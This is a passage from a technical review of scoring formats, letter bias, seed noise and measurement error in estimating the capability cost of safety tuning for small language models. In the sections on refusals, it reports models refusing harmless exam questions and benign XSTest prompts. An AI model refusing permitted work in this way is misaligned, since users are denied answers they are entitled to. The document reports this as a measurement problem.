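The parent model did slightly better on MMLU with letters than with cloze scoring in tests by Gu and colleagues, so it could use letters in English to some extent. Either this ability did not carry over to Arabic questions or the additional training weakened it. Testing the same checkpoints on English questions would show which. Alyafeai and colleagues conclude that cloze scoring is the more reliable way to follow progress in pretraining. Their curves support that for this model, although a steadily rising cloze score can still understate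 a model's knowledge.

### Both formats on 22 models

Lee and colleagues argue that the better format depends mainly on the task. Without worked examples, letters gave higher scores on average on the five tests made up of ordinary questions, and cloze scoring gave higher scores on the three tests that involve completing a text. The 22 models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with cloze scoring on ARC-Challenge, but 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which teaches models to continue text, as cloze scoring on HellaSwag requires.

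They argue that letter binding alone cannot explain these results, because models that bind letters well on ARC still do badly with letters on HellaSwag. The objection is reasonable, but cloze scoring does not always give the higher score on HellaSwag. The chat version of Qwen3-8B got 25.9% with letters when it had no examples. With five worked examples, it got 84.0% with letters and 72.7% with cloze scoring.

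For Llama 3.2 1B, worked examples had the opposite effect:

| Test (Llama 3.2 1B, base) | Lettered, no examples | Cloze, no examples | Lettered, five examples | Cloze, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 67.4% | 55.0% | 46.0% | 68.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.3% | 35.5% | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| MMLU | 42.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 36.9% |
| HellaSwag | 25.1% | 62.7% | 25.5% | 63.4% |

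Without examples, lettered scoring gave higher scores than cloze scoring on five of the eight benchmarks, but with five examples, cloze scores were higher on all eight. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options and a chance level of 20%, adding the examples lowered the lettered score by 22 points and raised the cloze score by 19.

It is not clear why examples hurt the lettered scores. Lee and colleagues drew their examples at random and averaged the results of five draws, and the model may copy the letters that appear most often in the examples. That cannot fully explain the reversal, because Gu and colleagues chose examples with a balanced mix of letters and also found cloze scoring better for this model on every benchmark. Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller and newer model, does not show the reversal on MMLU. With five examples, its base version scored 54.4% with letters and 38.1% with cloze scoring.

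### Choosing a format for each question

Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which format suits each question, then scored the language model in that format. When they trained the classifier on human judgements, such as using cloze scoring only if an option completes the question as a sentence, the language model's accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower on MMLU and 17.0 points lower on OpenBookQA than with the better single format for the whole test.

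A classifier trained on the language models' own successes and failures raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, but lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU. Lee and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence of ability that a fixed format hides.

Another possible explanation is that the classifier had access to the correct answer. The description of the classifier lists the index of the answer among its inputs. If that means the position of the correct option, the classifier could use lettered scoring whenever that option had the letter the model defaults to, and cloze scoring otherwise. The model would then get all the questions with lettered scoring right, regardless of its ability to answer them.

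The size of the gains fits this explanation. On PIQA without examples, Llama 3.2 1B got 49.1% with letters, about what it would get by always giving the same letter, and 76.7% with cloze scoring. Routing questions by the answer's position would give 49.1% + 50.9% × 0.767 ≈ 88.1%, close to the reported 88.4%. On HellaSwag the same calculation gives 72.1%, close to the reported 71.8%. This agreement does not prove that the classifier exploited the answer key, but the gains are weak evidence of hidden ability until someone repeats the experiment without that input.

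### How instruction tuning changes the gap

Instruction tuning can teach a base model to use letters. Lee and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of the same models. On MMLU with five worked examples, the small ones scored as follows:

| Model | Lettered, base | Lettered, tuned | Cloze, base | Cloze, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 47.3% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7% | 61.6% | 42.2% | 40.9% |
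| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.4% | 48.3% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9% | 61.9% | 45.2% | 42.5% |

Tuning raised the lettered score of Llama 3.2 1B by 13.9 points but barely changed its cloze score. If the model had learned that much about the 57 subjects, its cloze score would probably have risen too. Tuning more plausibly improved its letter binding, the ability to match each answer to its letter. Without worked examples, the same tuning raised the lettered score by only 3.5 points, because the base model had handled letters better in that setting.

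Tuning does not always improve lettered scores. Both Qwen3 models scored lower in both formats after tuning. Their base versions could already use letters well, so tuning had less to teach them. Their cloze scores also fell, which suggests some loss that does not depend on the format. However, tuning may have changed how the models respond to prompts without chat formatting, which could lower both scores without any loss of knowledge.

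The content of the tuning data probably matters. Alyafeai and colleagues tuned their Arabic chat model on about 678,000 conversations. A larger language model wrote about 183,000 of these by turning web text, news and books into dialogues. Some of the dialogues were multiple-choice questions, mostly with options labelled A to D. The chat model had the second-best lettered score on ArabicMMLU among the small models they compared. Its cloze score also rose, from 41.1% to 45.5%, so the tuning did more than teach the lettered format.

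Most of the models that Alyafeai and colleagues tested scored higher with cloze scoring, especially those without chat training. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, gained the most from lettered scoring. Its lettered score put it ahead of the Arabic chat model, but its cloze score of 30.8% would place it among the weaker small models.

### Whether small models still need cloze scoring

In 2025 the OLMo 2 developers still ran cloze scoring alongside lettered scoring, following the standard of Gu and colleagues. In 2026 Lee and colleagues recommended that evaluators choose the format according to the question, not the size of the model. Their results partly support this. Small Qwen3 models do much better with letters on ordinary questions, but Llama 3.2 1B still does better with cloze scoring when the prompt contains worked examples. For text completion, cloze scoring is still the safer choice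 for models with 1–3B parameters, although Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better with letters on HellaSwag when given five examples.

The conflicting scores of Malik and colleagues' compressed model show that neither lettered nor cloze scoring is a neutral reference for the other. An estimate of the alignment tax is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the format, the length correction and the number of worked examples.

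Published scores often don't state which scoring format was used. Gu and colleagues found two scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, both with 25 worked examples. Meta, which developed the model, reported 78.6% with lettered scoring, and a public leaderboard reported 60.2% with cloze scoring. A researcher who used Meta's score as the baseline and then tested the model in the leaderboard's format after safety tuning would find an alignment tax of about 18 points, even if the tuning had changed nothing.

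## How can a change in answering habits fake or hide a capability loss?

Safety tuning can change a model's score without changing what it knows, even if a researcher uses the same prompt and grading rule before and after. Keeping these fixed avoids comparing a lettered score with a cloze score, but the score can still move if the tuned model favours a different letter, opens every answer with "Sure", or declines questions about ethics.

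### True change and instrument error

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, split a measured change into two parts:

measured change = true change + change in instrument error

Suppose a researcher measures refusals with a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help". The program catches 80% of real refusals and wrongly flags 10% of other answers. If safety tuning raises the true refusal rate from 50% to 60%, the measured rate rises from 45% to 52%, which is 7 points instead of 10. Error rates that stay the same before and after tuning can shrink a change, but they cannot create one, because the measured rate moves only if the true rate does. They also cannot reverse a change as long as the program flags real refusals more often than other answers.

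Now suppose the tuning also teaches the model a new way of declining, so that afterwards the program catches only 60% of refusals. The measured refusal rate falls from 45% to 40%, although the model refuses more often. If the true refusal rate had been 60% all along, the new wording alone would have lowered the measured rate from 52% to 40%.

Abbas and colleagues derive the general rule. Let s be the share of real refusals that the program catches and c the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone:

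measured change = (s + c − 1) × true change + (change in s) × new rate − (change in c) × (1 − new rate)

The s and c in the first bracket are the values before tuning. In the example, that bracket is 0.7, so the 10-point rise shrinks to 7 points. The remaining terms are zero unless tuning changes the program's errors. Here s drops from 0.8 to 0.6, which contributes −0.2 × 60 = −12 points and turns the 7-point rise into a 5-point fall.

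### Adding letter binding to the guessing model

The same thing can happen on a multiple-choice test. Let b be the chance that a known answer reaches its letter under lettered scoring, and let k again be the share of questions whose answers the model knows. If it guesses whenever it lacks the answer or fails to find the letter, then on a four-option test

score = kb + (1 − kb) / 4

While b stays constant, every point of knowledge lost takes 0.75b points off the score. With b at 0.5, a 10-point loss of knowledge costs 3.75 points, half of what it would cost a model with perfect letter binding. If b changes during the tuning, the score can move in either direction:

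| Case | k before → after | b before → after | Score before → after | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden loss | 40% → 30% | 0.5 → 0.9 | 40% → 45.25% | Bonus of 5.25 points |
| Faked loss | 40% → 40% | 0.9 → 0.5 | 52% → 40% | Tax of 12 points |

In the hidden-loss case, the model has lost a quarter of its knowledge, which lowers its score by 3.75 points. But it also gets better at choosing the right letter when it knows the answer, which adds 9 points, so the score rises overall. In the faked-loss case, the model knows as much as it did before, and the whole 12-point tax is measurement error.

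Because b cannot exceed 1, better letter binding can hide less lost knowledge in a model that starts with a higher b. A model that starts at 0.5 could lose half its knowledge with no fall in score, while one that starts at 0.9 could lose only a tenth. Hidden losses are therefore a particular risk when the "before" model is a base model that handles letters badly. If it already uses letters well, a faked loss is the larger risk.

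A single lettered score depends only on the product of k and b, so it cannot separate them. Instruction tuning raised Llama 3.2 1B's lettered MMLU score by 13.9 points, which, corrected for guessing, is a rise in kb from 11.2% to 29.7%. The model may have gained a lot of knowledge (k) while its letter binding (b) stayed the same. The rise fits equally well with b going from 0.3 to 0.9 while k fell from 37% to 33%. The model's steady cloze score counts against the first explanation but is too imprecise to rule out the second.

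The formula treats every failed binding as a random guess and so leaves out position preference.

### Letter preference

Fine-tuning can quickly change which answer letter a model tends to choose. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) tuned two generations of Llama models on bar-exam questions and found that Llama 2 chose C, and Llama 3 chose D, more often than those letters were correct. Llama 2's preference for C nearly disappeared after about 75 to 125 training examples, and Llama 3's preference for D also weakened. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that the fine-tuning data affects which letters a model prefers and how strongly.

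Chat tuning does not reliably remove a model's preference for certain answer letters. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) tested chat models on questions whose correct answers all had the same letter, and still found strong preferences in Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. On computer science questions, smaller models lost more accuracy than larger ones under such conditions. These three papers show that tuning can change letter preferences, but none of them used safety data, so they don't show how much safety tuning does.

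Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, work out how a letter preference reaches the answers. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once at each letter. A question "flips" if the model's choice changes between rotations. They prove that a common measure of bias, the spread in how often a model picks each letter, is the product of two quantities:

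spread = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and the skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are distributed across the letters. A model that flips on 80% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same spread, 0.04, as a model that flips on 20% with a skew of 0.20. A single bias figure could therefore stay level through safety tuning even if the model's behaviour changed a lot.

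Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, so weaker models generally had higher flip rates. A model's accuracy under two different rotations can differ by at most its flip rate, so a new letter preference after alignment has the most room to change a weak model's score. On tests with at least three options, moving every correct answer to the same letter changed accuracy by an average of 16.7 points between the best letter and the worst.

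A lower flip rate doesn't prove that a model's answers are better. When Ok and colleagues combined each model's probabilities from one ordering of the answer options and its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. Safety tuning could likewise make a model give the same wrong answers more consistently.

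### Chat-style openings

Lettered scoring usually considers only the first token of the answer, which suits a base model that has just read "Answer:". A chat model may plan to begin with something else. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared this method with the answers that chat models actually wrote on MMLU:

| Model | First-token score | Score of written answer | Questions where the two disagree |
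|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

The prompt told the models to give only one letter, but Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter was the third token. Under the simple guessing model, Gemma's first-token score implies that it knew about 7% of the answers, while its written answers imply about 34%. If tuning introduces an opening like this, a first-token test can show an alignment tax of many points that a user would never notice.

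Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found the same problem in other chat models. Among the Llama 2 models, disagreement between the two methods on MMLU fell from 51.4% at 7 billion parameters to 13.2% at 70 billion. Disagreement might be even higher at 1 to 3 billion parameters, but neither paper tested models of that size. Both papers grade tuned models in two ways but do not test the base models, so they show how large the error can be but not how much of it tuning caused.

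Tuning can also make a model more likely to answer with a letter. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that base Llama models gave little total probability to the answer letters unless the prompt contained worked examples, while chat versions tended to answer with a letter straight away. A grader can still rank letters to which a base model gives low probability, but it is then comparing continuations the model would hardly ever write.

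Grading written answers introduces its own errors, because a program has to find the model's choice in free text. On answers to opinion-survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that simple text matching identified the choice correctly 55% of the time, while a language model they had trained for the job did so 99% of the time. A tuned model that phrases its answers in a new way could lose points only because simple matching misreads them.

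### Refusals of harmless questions

Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse some requests, and the model sometimes refuses exam questions too. In tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. If a grader gives MMLU's 57 subjects equal weight, and the model would otherwise have scored 40% on this one, the refusals lower its overall score by 0.7 points. That drop is small compared with the gaps in the table above, but larger than the standard error of an MMLU score.

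Whether those points disappear depends on the grading method. Grading the written answer counts a refusal as wrong, while first-token grading takes the most probable answer letter even if the model would have refused. The first-token score is closer to measuring the model's knowledge, though users see the written answer. If both scores are called "capability," the refusals will appear as a tax under written-answer grading but not under first-token grading.

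Small models can also refuse too much. Abbas and colleagues gave eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. The models refused 18.6% of them on average, ranging from 2.0% to 45.6%. Those prompts are written to resemble dangerous requests, so ordinary school questions should trigger far fewer refusals. The risk of refusal is greatest on tests that mention crime, medicine or weapons.

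### Narrower output distributions

He et al. found that the chat models they tested were overconfident and that each was less well calibrated than its base model, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. They followed two 7B models through training. Llama's confidence on MMLU rose during SFT and again during RLHF. Mistral's confidence barely changed during SFT, then rose sharply during DPO.

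Higher confidence alone does not change a lettered score, because the most probable letter stays the most probable. It can change a cloze score, because the grader multiplies the probabilities of several words. In an invented example, options X and Y have two words each. The possible first words are X's, with a probability of 0.5, Y's, with 0.3, and a third word, with 0.2. X's second word has a probability of 0.5, tied with one alternative, and Y's has 0.9, so Y wins by 0.27 to 0.25. Squaring every probability and rescaling each distribution to add up to 1 makes the model more confident. X then scores 0.33 and Y 0.23, so the model's answer changes even though it ranks the possible next words in the same order at every step.

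Tuning may also change how much a question's wording affects a model's answer. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared base Llama 2 models with their RLHF-trained chat versions on survey questions. The chat versions reacted less to leading wording but more to changes that should make no difference, such as typos. The same prompt may therefore suit the tuned model less well than the base model.

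### When the knowledge is still there

In a controlled experiment, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, made a model appear to lose knowledge it still had. They trained the model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this later training, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

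To find out whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not have taught the model facts about people it left out, yet accuracy on those people returned to nearly 100%. When they retrained the model from the end of its training on the new people, accuracy still reached 96%. In the guessing model, b had fallen sharply and k had barely changed.

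Real losses also occur. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used similar biographies and trained a model only on new facts. Its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then declined slowly and permanently.

The proposed explanation for the collapse is that training on new facts pushes the representations of the old facts in one shared direction, towards the kind of answer in the new data. The model can no longer read out the old facts, but the differences between their representations survive. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, so further training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and do permanent damage.

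The collapse happened only when the new answers all came from one part of the range of possible answers. When they came from the whole range, the model forgot slowly and steadily. A safety dataset of near-identical refusals arguably resembles the first case, though Palit and colleagues did not test refusals. If it does, some of its apparent tax would be reversible, and a score taken during the collapse would overstate the lasting loss.

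It is uncertain how closely real safety tuning follows this pattern. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes evidence that some forms of post-training change refusals and response style more readily than knowledge, but cautions that this evidence comes from selected models and does not show that only style changes.

### Eight small models before and after quantization

The fullest study of measurement error in small models comes from Abbas and colleagues. They studied quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, rather than safety tuning. They tested eight instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits on the same questions. They then changed the measurement method while keeping the models fixed.

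One of their benchmarks was HaluEval, on which a model chooses between a correct answer and a false one, so guessing scores 50%. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the effect of going from 16 to 4 bits depended on the grading rule:

| Grading rule | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cloze, averaged per token | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, summed | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 points |
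| Lettered, average of original and reversed order | −7.3 points |

HaluEval always lists the correct answer first, so a weaker preference for the first position lowers the lettered score. The two lettered results imply a drop of about 1.0 point in the reversed order, which suggests that the weaker position preference caused roughly 6 points of the 13.6-point drop. The other 7 or so appear in both orders, yet the score on the same questions rises by a large amount under the standard cloze rule.

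Some models chose almost entirely by position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in the original order and 0.5% with the options reversed. TinyLlama-1.1B leaned the other way, scoring 18.8% and 80.2%. Both models averaged about 49% over the two orders, which is roughly chance. If training reversed SmolLM2-135M's preference, its score on the original order could fall by 97 points with no loss of knowledge.

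Quantizing to 4 bits significantly changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option. The rate rose in five models and fell in three, by as much as 11 points. Shifts on single benchmarks could be far larger, such as SmolLM2-360M's 59.5-point rise on ARC-Easy.

Abbas and colleagues then asked whether cloze and lettered scoring at least agree on which changes are large. They compared 64 changes, from eight models at two reduced precisions on four sets of questions. Scores in both formats contain random error, so they would not correlate perfectly even if both formats measured the same change. To estimate the highest correlation to expect, they split the questions into random halves many times and checked how well each format agreed with itself. The reliability was 0.70 for cloze and 0.84 for lettered scoring, which gives a ceiling of about √(0.70 × 0.84) ≈ 0.77, while the actual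 correlation between the formats was 0.10.

By comparison, averaged and summed cloze scores correlated at 0.60, close to their ceiling of 0.62. Position preference did not fully explain the disagreement between cloze and lettered scoring. Even after lettered scores were averaged over every rotation of the options, their correlation with cloze scores was only 0.13. The two methods seem to measure partly different abilities in these models.

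Scoring rules also often disagreed within a format. Ten changes were statistically significant under the usual cloze rule, but only one stayed significant in the same direction under both the summed and PMI rules.

### A yes-or-no habit that looks like damage

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gives the clearest case of a change in answering habits that looks like a capability loss. SmolLM2-135M's accuracy on it fell by 10.7 points at 4 bits, but the model could barely tell the two answers apart at either precision. Abbas and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, and it rose from 0.517 to 0.553.

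The share of questions the model answered "yes" fell from 58% to 19%, while the correct answer is "yes" 62% of the time. A model that answered at random in those proportions would score 51.9% before and 42.6% after, a fall of 9.4 points. A new preference for "no" can therefore account for almost all of the apparent damage in a model that had little ability to lose. Safety tuning could plausibly create the same preference, since training a model to decline requests also trains it to say no.

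### Errors in the measure of safety

Measurements of the safety gain reported alongside the tax also contain error. Abbas and colleagues first counted refusals of harmful requests by searching the first 200 characters of each answer for listed phrases. On a sample labelled by two people, this method found only 33.3% of the refusals. It missed some because one model family's answers used a curly apostrophe that wasn't in the list, and others because they came after a long preamble. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases in the sample, so the method would do better on typical answers. A corrected version found 80%.

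By the corrected count, refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. Using the human labels to adjust for the counter's errors reduced the drop to 3.6 points, of which about 2.6 became harmful answers. The adjustment assumes that the counter errs equally often at both precisions on answers of the same type. The researchers could not verify this because they had only 100 labelled answers and agreement between the two labellers was fairly low.

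*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared two automatic judges of fine-tuned models, one that looked for harmful content and one that looked for compliance with the request. The judges agreed less on smaller models, possibly because those models write less coherent answers. If researchers match two small models on safety, the match may therefore depend on which judge they use.

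### What carries over to safety tuning

Much of the evidence from Abbas and colleagues concerns the models before quantization. The extreme position preferences and the gap between cloze and lettered scores were already present at 16 bits, so a researcher who starts safety tuning from one of these models will have both problems from the outset. The distinction between true change and instrument error also applies to any intervention, including safety tuning.

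The sizes and directions of the changes do not carry over from quantization to safety tuning. Quantization rounds the weights without training the model towards any new behaviour, whereas safety tuning deliberately changes what the model writes. Safety tuning could well have a larger effect on answering habits, and perhaps one that is more consistent across models. The correlation of 0.10 was measured under quantization, and safety tuning might give a higher or lower one. A further finding matters only for tests run at 8 bits, where changing which questions were processed together changed up to 6.4% of the answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits.

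No published study appears to do the same for safety tuning by applying several grading rules to the same small models before and after. The closest is Lee and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, which doesn't separate safety training from the rest of the tuning. In that comparison, Llama 3.2 3B gained 3.9 points after tuning under lettered scoring but lost 1.3 under cloze scoring.

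## How far do scores move when only the random seed changes?

Changing only the training seed can change a model's score after safety tuning. Researchers have measured this effect only a few times for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the measurements range from well under one point to several points.

### Four sources of variation

Chance enters a before-and-after comparison in four places:

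| Source | What varies | What reduces it | Does testing both models on the same questions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of questions | Which questions the test contains | More questions | Yes, often a lot |
| Training seed | Starting values and order of the training data | More training runs | No |
| Decoding seed | The random choice of each word in a written answer | Several answers per question | No |
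| Prompt and worked examples | Wording, and which examples precede the question | Averaging over several prompts | Only if both models react to the prompt in the same way |

Lettered and cloze scoring have no decoding seed, because the grader reads the model's probabilities directly. Decoding affects scores when a model writes out its answer, as on GSM8K. Worked examples can also change scores a great deal, as they did for Llama 3.2 1B.

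The training seed can set both a model's starting values and the order of its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times with different starting values, five times with different data orders, and five times with both changed. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's error at predicting text) was 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082 respectively. If the two sources of error were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Either source alone apparently produced most of the spread, so fixing the data order does not remove most of the seed noise.

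### Counting flipped answers

Suppose a model gets 480 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions right before safety tuning and 445 after it, a loss of 3.0 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of about 2.0 points, but a researcher can get a smaller one by comparing the models question by question. These counts are invented:

| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning |
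|---|---|---|
| **Right before tuning** | 400 | 80 |
| **Wrong before tuning** | 45 | 647 |

The McNemar test uses only the 125 questions on which the two models differ. If tuning made no difference to accuracy, each of these flips would be equally likely to go either way, so about half should be losses. The test statistic is

(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (80 − 45)² / 125 = 9.8

Chance alone would produce a value this large about twice in a thousand tries. The standard error of the paired difference is about √125 / 1,172, or 0.95 points, which is less than half the unpaired standard error.

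Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them barely changes. Pairing helps much less near chance. If two models are guessing and each scores 28%, one would be right and the other wrong on about 40% of the questions.

The McNemar test compares two finished models, so it can't measure how much results vary between seeds. The 80 losses and 45 gains came from one safety run, and a run with another seed might have produced 65 losses and 60 gains on the same questions. A very small p-value shows that this tuned model is worse than its starting model, but not that the safety data made it worse.

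*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that 7B models fine-tuned for an image task disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions when they differed only in seed. If all 32 changed predictions moved the score in the same direction, it would shift by 3.2 points. A larger training set had seemed to help in single runs at one seed, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with three other seeds.

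### Seed noise in 2–3B models

In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) provide some of the few measurements of how scores vary with the seed for dense models of this size, which use all their parameters for every token. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B on 9,000 instruction examples in Nepali written with Latin letters, using three seeds for each model. They then scored 1,000 written answers with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's characters and words match a reference.

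The standard deviation between seeds was 0.97 points for Qwen, 0.76 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma. Pant and colleagues also calculated two kinds of 95% interval for each difference between models. They calculated the paired interval by resampling the test questions with the trained models held fixed, and the seed interval from the spread between runs with the questions held fixed.

| Comparison | Difference in chrF++ | Paired interval | Seed interval |
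|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B minus Llama-3.2-3B | −1.50 | −1.92 to −1.06 | −3.09 to 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B minus Qwen2.5-3B | −1.59 | −2.01 to −1.14 | −3.58 to 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B minus Llama-3.2-3B | +0.68 | 0.26 to 1.10 | −0.98 to 2.33 |

In all three rows, the paired interval excludes zero and the seed interval includes it. The seed intervals are wide partly because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, so they don't rule out real differences. But reporting only the paired interval would make the results look much more certain than they are.

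Pant and colleagues also calculated the probability each model assigned to the reference answers. This measure was far steadier, varying much less between seeds than between models. Llama did clearly better than Qwen on it, but Llama's written answers matched the references no better than Qwen's. Low seed noise therefore doesn't guarantee that a measure captures what a researcher wants to know.

Another run, a repeat of Qwen2.5-3B at seed 42, failed when its validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 training steps, though the loss then recovered. Pant and colleagues excluded the run under a rule they acknowledge writing after seeing its test scores. Their standard deviations cover only the runs that did not fail.

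### Three runs of a Greek fine-tune

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a much larger seed effect. They were teaching models to reason in Greek and had spent several weeks comparing training recipes by benchmark score. When the scores did not improve, they built five more training corpora. Eventually they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed.

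Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 36 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The seed set the starting values of those matrices and the order of the data. The test had 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so decoding added no randomness.

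| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

When only the random seed changes, scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7 points. Every difference between recipes that the researchers had interpreted was smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

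Much of the drop came from logic. Each logic question has one of three answers (True, False or Unknown), and the logic score averages the model's recall, the share of questions it gets right, over these three classes. In one case, changing the seed cut recall for True from 84.7% to 17.3% and left the other two classes unchanged. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in the model's default answer from True to Unknown, not to a change in capability. The 67.4-point fall lowers the logic score by about 22 points and the three-part average by about 7.5, almost the whole gap between the good runs and the bad one.

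Changing the seed can therefore cause the same kinds of measurement error that safety tuning can, such as a new default answer or a new way of phrasing answers. In the bad run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, which made them harder to grade. Other behaviour hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, with median reasoning lengths between 132 and 152 words.

More seeds would not have caught every error, because a flaw in how the test elicited answers affected every run in the same direction. All twelve fine-tuned models scored below the base model on common sense, by 3.0 points, which looked like a well-replicated loss. When the researchers asked 300 of the same questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

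The 4.4-point figure has serious limits as a guide to small models. It comes from three runs of one configuration, and one of those runs collapsed. The model has 36 billion parameters in total, though the models in the study use only 3.6 to 4.0 billion at a time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that a router decides which parts of the network receive training signal, so a different starting point could change the course of training. They did not test a dense model, and the fine-tuning taught Greek reasoning, not safety.

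### How many runs a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula to work out how many seeds each recipe, or arm, needs:

runs per arm ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. To reach significance in 90% of experiments, the true difference must be another 1.28 standard deviations above that threshold. Setting Δ equal to 3.24 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

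With σ at 4.4 points, it takes about 11 runs per arm to detect a 6.3-point effect, the largest in the Greek study, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. The researchers did not have the budget for even 11 runs per arm.

With one run per arm, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or about 6.2 points. If two recipes were equally good and the spread were normal, their scores would still differ by more than 3 points about 63% of the time. A 3-point alignment tax measured between one safety run and one control run would therefore be very weak evidence of a real tax.

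Comparing the tuned model with a fixed starting checkpoint needs fewer runs, because only the tuned model has training noise. The standard deviation falls back to 4.4 points and the factor of 2 drops out of the formula, so about 6 runs would detect a 6.3-point loss, but this design has no control run.

The required number of runs depends heavily on σ:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm for a 1-point tax | For a 2-point tax | For a 3-point tax |
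|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 points | 84 | 21 | 10 |
| 4.4 points | 407 | 102 | 46 |

The first row is close to the spread in the Nepali study, although chrF++ points are not accuracy points. Three runs are too few for a researcher to choose a row with much confidence. The 95% interval for σ in the Greek study is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting a 6.3-point effect could take from 3 to about 400 runs.

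The formula also assumes that scores spread evenly around their average. Two good runs and one collapse suggest instead that most runs score similarly and a few fail. If one run in ten fails, all three runs will succeed 73% of the time, and the researcher will conclude that the recipe is stable.

One accuracy effect in the Greek study was statistically significant when all the runs were pooled, but the evidence is weakened because the runs also used different versions of the training data. Models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6 over six runs, while models that then trained on ordinary conversations as well averaged 66.7 over nine. The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairs, and fewer than one in a thousand random shuffles of the labels gave so large a gap. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled labels only within each data version, the p-value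 rose to 0.125, though the lowest this test could have given was 0.0625.

### Seeds and test formats in pretraining

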